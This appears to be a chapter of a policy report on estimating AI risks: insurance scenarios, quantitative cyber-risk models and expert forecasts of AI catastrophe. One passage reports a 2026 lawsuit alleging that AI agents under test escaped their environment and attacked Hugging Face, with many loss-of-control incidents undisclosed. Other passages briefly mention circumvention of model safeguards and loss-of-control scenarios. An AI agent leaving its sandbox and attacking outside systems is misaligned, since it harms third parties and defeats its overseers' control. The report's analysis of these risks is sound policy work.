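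Even sceptical underwriters need data or models to estimate losses. For the Atlanta bomb, they have policy records and can calculate roughly where the contamination would spread. The Treasury Department has also bought a commercial model of terrorist attacks. Cyber insurers have less information. Carpenter and colleagues cite a review of the field that found few empirical studies of how severe the losses are, and methods that relied almost entirely on past events. Underwriters would have no past claims for a loss of control over AI. Causal risk models, which divide an event into steps and estimate each one, can at least show where experts disagree about how such a loss would happen.

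Underwriters will not be able to correct their estimates quickly from experience either. If the payment-system attack has a yearly chance of 2%, the probability of a decade without one is about 82%. If the yearly chance is really 0.2%, the probability is about 98%. A decade without an attack is therefore only 1.2 times as likely under the lower figure, so it would give underwriters little evidence that their estimate was ten times too high. For the rarest events, an underwriter's probability estimate may be little more than expert opinion. The loss estimates are usually more useful, because engineers and insurers can check parts of them, such as the daily cost of a payment outage.

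### Is the list complete?

Analysts cannot prove that a list of scenarios is complete, however long it is. Carpenter and colleagues exclude risks that nobody has imagined from their estimate, and they warn that people who have speculated at length may become overconfident and underestimate those risks.

Ecologists use a method for counting fish that can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards have been missed. Suppose two teams work separately, one listing 20 hazards and the other 15, with ten hazards on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30. Together the teams have listed 25 different hazards, so about five are missing.

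The calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams of computer scientists who have read the same reports will produce similar lists, and the method will estimate that few hazards are missing even if both teams have overlooked the same ones. Carpenter and colleagues recommend diverse teams and audits of how the teams choose scenarios, but neither can reveal a hazard that nobody can imagine. Low overlap between the lists is therefore good evidence that the search should continue, but high overlap is only weak evidence that it can stop.

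A regulator who accepts that the list of hazards is incomplete can favour measures that would help against many harms, which is the idea behind robust decision making. Incident reporting is one such measure, because companies can report failures that scenario writers did not predict.

### Was the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable?

A lawsuit in California shows why it can matter whether a hazard was identified before it occurred. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had called it an "unprecedented cyber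 incident". A company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because an unprecedented event can still have been imagined beforehand. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If so, the general hazard had been imagined, but the warnings could have referred either to criminals using AI or to a company's own agents acting without instructions. The state makes a stronger argument when it alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment. If the court accepts this, OpenAI failed at monitoring and response, and a longer list of hazards would not have prevented that failure.

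The suit also bears on who has the information to write good scenarios. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Outside scenario writers would not have known about the rest.

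The state is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants court orders and civil penalties. Whatever the outcome, companies may become reluctant to write detailed scenarios because the state is using OpenAI's past warnings against it. This is an argument for having a public body write them, as the Treasury does for terrorism. Having a public body write scenarios would also help courts avoid hindsight. Kolt, following Taleb, describes extreme events of this kind as difficult to predict but easy to explain afterwards. A dated scenario from before July 2026, with an estimated probability, would be better evidence of what people could foresee than an explanation either side wrote after the attack.

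## Estimating the size of AI risks with quantitative models

A scenario describes how a harm could happen, but a cost-benefit analysis also requires an estimate of how much of that harm to expect. An underwriter can assign a single figure to a whole scenario, but other people will find that figure hard to check. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts instead break an accident or an attack into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results.

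### How engineers estimate rare accidents

Quantitative risk modeling comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. There were too few reactor disasters to estimate their probability directly, but engineers could estimate how often pumps, valves and generators failed. The study used diagrams called event trees and fault trees to calculate the probability of a disaster from these estimates.

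An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks in one reactor in 1,000 each year. Emergency cooling then either works or fails. If it fails, the containment building either holds or leaks.

A fault tree works backwards from one of these failures to its causes. Here, emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if the power supply fails. Each pump fails one time in 100 and the power supply one time in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. For two independent causes, either of which is enough, the rule is

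P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B),

which gives emergency cooling a failure probability of about 0.0011.

The last step is to multiply the probabilities along the branch of the event tree that ends in a leak. Each probability must be conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier events on the branch have happened. If containment leaks one time in ten after the cooling fails, the yearly chance of a release is 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1, or about one in nine million.

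Analysts can calculate this number without observing a release, but the calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If both pumps contain the same faulty part, the second might fail half the times that the first does. The chance of both failing would then rise to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, making a release more than five times as likely.

### From an AI test score to a sum of money

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted this procedure to AI. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their method has six steps:

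1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as test scores.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as those scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total loss.

A companion report, also from December 2025, shows the method in use. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For each one, the expected yearly loss is

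number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The team kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine scenarios are not a representative sample of cybercrime. An increase in most of them does not show that AI makes most cyberattacks worse.

The report details one baseline, for ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand payment. This baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, whereas the baseline in a cost-benefit analysis is a world without the rule. The cyber models compare their baseline with a world in which AI does help attackers, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Only the part of that harm that a rule would prevent counts as a benefit of the rule.

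To estimate the number of attackers, the team started with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by others. They estimated what share were groups of about ten people (a third), attacked companies of this size (40%), both stole and encrypted data (40%), and broke in through flaws in public-facing software (29%). That left about ten groups. Some of these shares differed between sources, and in one source 96% of ransomware cases involved data theft. Using 96% instead of 40% for the share that both stole and encrypted data would have more than doubled the number of groups.

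For the probability of success, the team used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics that the US organisation MITRE maintains. The main uncertain inputs were these:

| Factor, without AI | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
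| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Four more steps lead up to the removal of the stolen data, and each has a most likely value of 85% or 90%. Multiplying the most likely values for all eight steps gives an attack about an 8% chance of getting that far. The chance would be 0.2% with every step at its low value and 47% with every step at its high value. The estimate is therefore very uncertain even before the model accounts for AI.

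The team chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of AI capability. Cybench contains 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. The experts then estimated each factor again, assuming that attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular task and every easier one.

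The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks, each expert had to do this 50 times per round.

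This took so long that the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario described above. For the other scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five invented professional profiles and asking it for the same kinds of estimates. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies these values to get a yearly loss. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution that shows how often the loss exceeds any given amount. The eight steps will rarely all be at their high values in the same draw, so the simulation avoids treating the most extreme combination as typical.

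### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Invoice fraud through phishing emails showed the largest increase. Expected losses were even higher for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

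The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason the simulated experts gave was that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetric ones. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $41 million one time in ten, so the average is 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $41 million = $5 million. If an estimator thinks AI doubles the usual cost and answers "about $2 million" with a narrow range, the estimate leaves out the rare expensive attack, and the average drops by 60% although the estimator meant to raise it.

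In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

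The human estimates are also an uncertain benchmark. The nine experts disagreed most about quantities, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The average of the experts' combined distribution was above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high values strongly affected it.

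Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but they think the models can help set priorities, for example by showing which steps of an attack AI makes easier. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, although even a ranking of the nine scenarios depends largely on one AI model's judgement. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask AI systems to estimate the risks of AI, and more capable systems might slant their answers.

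### Which study would narrow the range?

A simpler example shows how a model can direct research even when its total is uncertain. Suppose criminals make 200 attacks of some kind each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The expected loss is 200 × 0.05 × $20 million = $200 million a year. AI multiplies the number of attempts by a, which is between 1 and 2, and the chance of success by s, which is between 1 and 4. The added loss is

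$200 million × (a × s − 1).

It runs from zero, if AI changes nothing, to $200 million × (2 × 4 − 1) = $1.4 billion a year.

The success multiplier accounts for most of this spread. Raising s alone to 4 adds $600 million, and raising a alone to 2 adds $200 million. The remaining $600 million appears only when both rise. Murray and colleagues divide up such joint effects by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Since log 4 is twice log 2, success accounts for two-thirds of the largest possible increase and attempts for one-third.

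A regulator who can pay for one study should therefore measure success. Researchers could ask two groups of professional security testers to break into copies of company networks, one group with an AI system and the other without. Suppose the results put s between 1.5 and 2. The table compares this with learning the exact number of attempts:

| What the regulator learns | Attempts multiplied by | Success multiplied by | Added loss per year |
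|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 | $0 to $1.4 billion |
| The exact change in attempts | 1.5 | 1 to 4 | $100 million to $1 billion |
| A better range for success | 1 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | $100 million to $600 million |

An imprecise study of success narrows the range more than perfect information about attempts would. But such studies are expensive and can only test existing AI systems. The expert estimates were meant to cover future systems.

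### Bands instead of single numbers

Where the evidence is weak, assessors can report a band rather than a single number. The 2025 "PRA for AI" framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapts probabilistic risk assessment in this way. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of life it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. Murray and colleagues consider this search systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios.

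Assessors then assign each scenario a likelihood band and a severity level, and use a table to convert the pair into one of ten risk levels. Under the framework, they estimate likelihood by multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 80%, 10% and 5%, this gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4%. Since the bands span orders of magnitude, an assessor might report only that the probability is between 0.1% and 1%.

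Experts can agree on a band even when the evidence cannot resolve their differences. If one of them thought that 2% of misuse would lead to harm, rather than 5%, the estimate would fall from 0.4% to 0.16%, which is in the same band. However, the band may be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion and a rule that prevents it entirely costs $30 million. At 0.4%, the rule's expected benefit is $40 million, which exceeds its cost. Across the band, from 0.1% to 1%, the benefit ranges from $10 million, which is less than the cost, to $100 million.

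Reporting only the 0.4% would hide this problem. A band is therefore better than a point estimate when assessors cannot defend the exact figure, but it makes risks harder to compare, since probabilities of 0.11% and 0.9% would look the same. The distributions in the cyber models keep more of the information, though they are worth the extra work only if the experts' ranges are informative.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

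Engineers can list most of a reactor's parts and how each one fails, whereas no list of AI hazards is complete. The six-step method works especially poorly for new types of attack. If nobody currently attempts one, the baseline number of attackers is zero, so multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats would need a different approach.

Known cybersecurity threats from AI are easier to model than other known threats. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent of the ATT&CK catalogue for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control over AI. Murray and colleagues designed their method for those risks too, but have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market.

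#### Test scores and real harm

A benchmark score shows that a system can perform a task under test conditions, but the resulting harm also depends on how many criminals will use that ability, against whom and with what success. The cyber models link scores to harm entirely through expert judgement, because no data connect the two directly.

The benchmark scores are weakest as evidence for phishing, where the estimated effect is largest. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can deceive people, yet the team used them for every factor, including those in the phishing scenario. An expert had to infer how well a system would write a fraudulent email from its skill at hacking puzzles. The increase for phishing may well be real, since the simulated experts pointed to AI's ability to personalise emails, but the scores are poor evidence for its size.

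The risk models also assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by altering a freely available AI model. Murray and colleagues justify this by citing evidence that people could still get round the safeguards on leading AI models. Because of this assumption, the risk models cannot show the benefit of better safeguards, which a regulator considering a safeguards rule would want to know. The team suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets full access.

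More realistic tests would help, and workshop participants welcomed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, in which AI systems attempt attacks under conditions closer to real ones. However, comparisons with attackers who don't use AI will become harder, because records of unaided attacks will run out as AI becomes part of ordinary work.

#### Steps that rise together

An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. If experts underestimate one ability, they may well underestimate the other. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent, partly because modelling the relationships between them is demanding. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten inputs has 45.

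In the earlier example, suppose for illustration that every value in each range is equally likely. If the multipliers for attempts and success vary independently, the average added loss is $550 million, and there is about a 9% chance that it exceeds $1 billion. If they always rise together, the average is $600 million, but the chance of exceeding $1 billion is about 21%. Whether the multipliers vary together therefore matters much more to a regulator worried about very large losses than to one who looks only at the average.

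The cyber models partly address the problem. Experts estimated each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, and the simulation took all its values from one expert at a time, so a pessimist's estimates stay together. But the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average losses, which Murray and colleagues accept is a poor way to capture rare, enormous attacks.

#### Opponents who react

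Cyber risk differs from the risk of a pump failing because criminals can look for another way to attack after companies fix a weakness. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, moved from encrypting and stealing data to only stealing it. Companies improve their defences in response to such changes, sometimes with AI. The cyber models include the help AI gives attackers but not the help it gives defenders, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt it faster.

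Leaving out AI's benefits to defenders could change the sign of the result. In the worked example, suppose that AI-assisted defences halve the chance that any attack succeeds. Yearly losses then fall from $200 million to $100 million if AI gives attackers no advantage, and rise to $800 million if it gives them the largest advantage in the range. The effect of AI then ranges from a saving of $100 million to an added loss of $600 million, instead of from zero to an added loss of $1.4 billion.

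Jackson and some of the same colleagues have proposed a different model that does include defences. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it can represent how defences affect attacks but not how attackers respond to those defences. Simulations of many interacting attackers and defenders could include such responses, but they would require estimates of more inputs.

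Several workshop participants thought that current methods give a lower bound on AI risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. That may be true of total risk, but the estimate for any single scenario could be too high, because leaving out defenders and assuming full access to AI both raise it.

#### Models that age quickly

The systems that the cyber report treats as the state of the art were more than a year old by December 2026. Tying the estimates to benchmarks was meant to keep them current. When a developer releases a new system, an assessor can look up the estimate for its score without gathering the experts again. This works only until systems can solve the hardest benchmark task, because after that AI can keep improving without changing the estimated risk.

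Jackson and colleagues report general agreement that risk models need updating when the evidence changes, for instance after a new type of attack or the release of a much more capable system, as well as on fixed dates. They suggest recording every assumption and the evidence for it, so that people can see which estimates a new finding affects. Participants doubted that there was enough money or staff to keep up.

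Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose automating risk estimation. Their system would predict how a deployed AI system will behave and use any difference between the prediction and the actual behaviour to revise its estimates of the risk from the data, the hardware and the model. It could then restrict whichever component seemed responsible. The proposal is theoretical, and its mathematical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions. Someone would still have to specify how bad each outcome is, and watching a system's behaviour provides little information about a catastrophe that has no early signs.

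### Checking a model before the disaster

Modellers cannot check a model of a future AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers can with floods, and the model is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the model instead. For example, modellers could predict how much an AI system will help beginners with one step of an attack, then compare the prediction with the result of a controlled trial. If the prediction is badly wrong, the rest of the model deserves less trust.

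Sensitivity analysis is another partial check. The modeller changes one input at a time and sees how much the total changes, as with attempts and success in the example. This shows which mistakes in the inputs would matter most, but not whether anyone has made them or whether the model describes the world accurately.

The workshop also favoured building several models of the same risk. Suppose one model estimates AI's added losses at $300 million a year and another at $900 million, but in both, faster software repairs would prevent more of the losses than staff training. A regulator could choose between those two measures without knowing which total is right. The agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or the same crime statistics. It also doesn't help a regulator decide whether either measure is worth its cost, because that depends on the total.

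### How much of this developers do

Leading AI developers have published safety frameworks for managing severe risks. These mostly set capability thresholds, where the company promises to add certain safeguards if a test shows that a system has reached a certain level of ability. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk. Such a threshold does not show how likely a harm is or how much the safeguards reduce it.

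*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 16% for identifying risks, which includes risk modelling, and 17% for analysing and evaluating them. A company that copied the best practices among the twelve would have scored 47% for identifying risks and 39% for analysing and evaluating them. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

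The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less internally than it has published. SaferAI's researchers also helped develop both the quantitative method and the framework behind the criteria, so SaferAI is not a neutral judge. A developer who thinks such numbers are misleading would lose marks for leaving them out. However, the description of the frameworks as based on capability does not depend on the scoring, and Jackson and colleagues reached a similar view in 2026.

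The law has not yet settled what developers should do instead. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define them, so two companies could both comply and produce estimates that nobody can compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and that newer safety practices sometimes conflict with established risk management.

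Some workshop participants wanted developers to build at least the basic models and independent evaluators to be free to challenge those models. Participants suggested sharing the general findings widely but the details only with trusted technical bodies, because the details could help an attacker. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before they have a remedy.

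## Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

The cyber models used expert judgement to fill gaps between counts of things such as ransomware groups. There is almost nothing to count for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, so researchers who want a number usually ask people to estimate the probability of the whole event. It is doubtful whether these estimates are probabilities in Knight's sense, but policymakers hear them anyway, so it matters how researchers obtain them and whether anyone can check them.

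### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to give people a reason to think hard and answer honestly. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero. Someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The same forecast scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

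Neither rule is much use for a question about the year 2100, because the organisers cannot wait that long to pay the winners. One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. It assumes that careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, so forecasters can best predict other careful people's answers by thinking carefully about the question themselves.

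### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to improve predictions, used both kinds of scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on AI and other dangers, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about geopolitics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams, and could win money for persuading others.

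According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Extinction included a fall in world population to below 5,000.

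People in the same group also disagreed widely. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, reports that a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Among superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1% or more, and the lowest quarter's estimates were too close to zero to see on the graph.

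Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views because they didn't expect to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

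The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about extinction.

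The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey of 912 college graduates that the institute ran alongside the tournament. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median was then one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for the eightfold gap between the experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters'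 0.38%.

### Surveys from 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). In May and June 2026, the survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert's estimates were 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

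The panel thinks a smaller disaster is much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were sceptical in 2022 about the largest outcomes, for which there is also the least evidence, but their higher estimate here shows that they are not generally less worried about AI than experts are.

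People who work on preventing such disasters give much higher estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers acknowledge that most of them had already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated attention. A commenter noted that the tournament's participants had disagreed even more. Excluding seven who answered zero, their estimates of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

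| Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentage format | Extinction caused by AI | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" format | Extinction caused by AI | 1 in 30 million |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |
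| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 10% |

These figures cannot show whether concern has risen since 2022, because the surveys asked different people about different outcomes.

The panel's scenarios are also open to dispute. *A major flaw* (2025), a critical post on an online forum, argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to human-level AI. If so, the 2% does not apply to a world in which AI stalls, because nobody asked the panel about one. Another criticism was about a question that asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events. A forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress has not given rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute revised its report after this criticism.

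A regulator also cannot treat the difference between 2% and 10% as the benefit of slowing AI down, because the forecasters may have imagined other differences between the two scenarios, such as how governments respond. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem about the baseline. An astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so each forecaster has to guess how much of this work to include.

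### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept AI risk forecasting as an academic exercise but reject it as a basis for public policy. They argue that a forecaster must justify a probability to sceptics with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate predictions, and that none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

Past cases help forecasters estimate a probability only if they resemble the event in question. A car insurer can look at similar drivers, and its estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it chooses. Forecasters considering whether Greece would leave the euro could look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties, although the choice was less clear. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties. Narayanan and Kapoor object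 that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI forecasters have similarly tried to predict when AI will match humans by estimating how many computations the brain performs. Their assumptions are much less well supported than those about asteroids, and the predicted date is not evidence about whether people would lose control of AI.

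The remaining basis for these estimates is judgement. The tournament's participants wrote down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found to be mostly speculation. For example, participants suggested that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

### Two forecasters and a hundred million predictions

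We often trust people whose judgement we can't examine if they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that we couldn't tell from a good track record whether someone exaggerates rare risks.

Forecasters F and G each predict a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

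For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, forecaster F gives 0.1% and forecaster G gives 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F scores ln 0.999 = −0.001 and G scores ln 0.99 = −0.010, so F is slightly ahead. If it does happen, F scores ln 0.001 = −6.9 and G scores ln 0.01 = −4.6, so G is well ahead despite being the worse forecaster. On average, F leads by less than 0.007.

G's minimum forecast, ε, is 0.01. For events rarer than this, F's average lead is roughly proportional to ε. Only a fraction ε of all events are that rare, so the lead per forecast across all events is on the order of ε², or 0.0001. Luck affects scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, which gives the average of N scores a standard deviation of √(0.1 ÷ N). After a million forecasts this is about 0.0003, three times F's lead. After 100 million it is about 0.00003, a third of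 the lead, which is small enough for the lead to be detected. The number of forecasts needed to detect the lead grows as 1 ÷ ε⁴. With the Brier score, F's lead is only on the order of ε³, so the number grows as 1 ÷ ε⁶, which is a trillion when ε is 0.01.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one may score better because of the questions it happened to get. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical for every event with a probability above 1%, and most of the luck cancels. Roughly 100,000 questions would then give F a 95% chance of finishing ahead. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

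However, nobody has 1,000 settled questions about rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe. A record on other rare events, such as dam failures, would help only if skill at judging dams carried over to AI. The lack of comparable events therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case more than the thought experiment does. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers, doesn't solve this problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it worked as well as ordinary scoring in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, but those forecasters had evidence to work from. Without evidence, the safest prediction is the last published median.

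### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that expert estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. People who work on AI safety can also give high estimates to show commitment. The tournament offers some support for this suspicion, since the group with more ties to effective altruism gave higher estimates, although that group also knew more about AI.

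Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about incentives is weaker. They infer that uncertain forecasters should report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. But the rule rewards reporting the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, the best report is about 1%, which is also the figure to use in an expected-value calculation.

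They decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people. In their view, a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned developers from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, it would have to justify the ban to everyone it made worse off, and experts' estimate of a 3% chance of catastrophe would not be enough.

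### Replies to the argument

Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. This is a good objection to the principle as Narayanan and Kapoor state it. The objection does not apply to a weaker version, that a burdensome rule needs reasons outsiders can examine. American courts already ask for something close to this from agencies.

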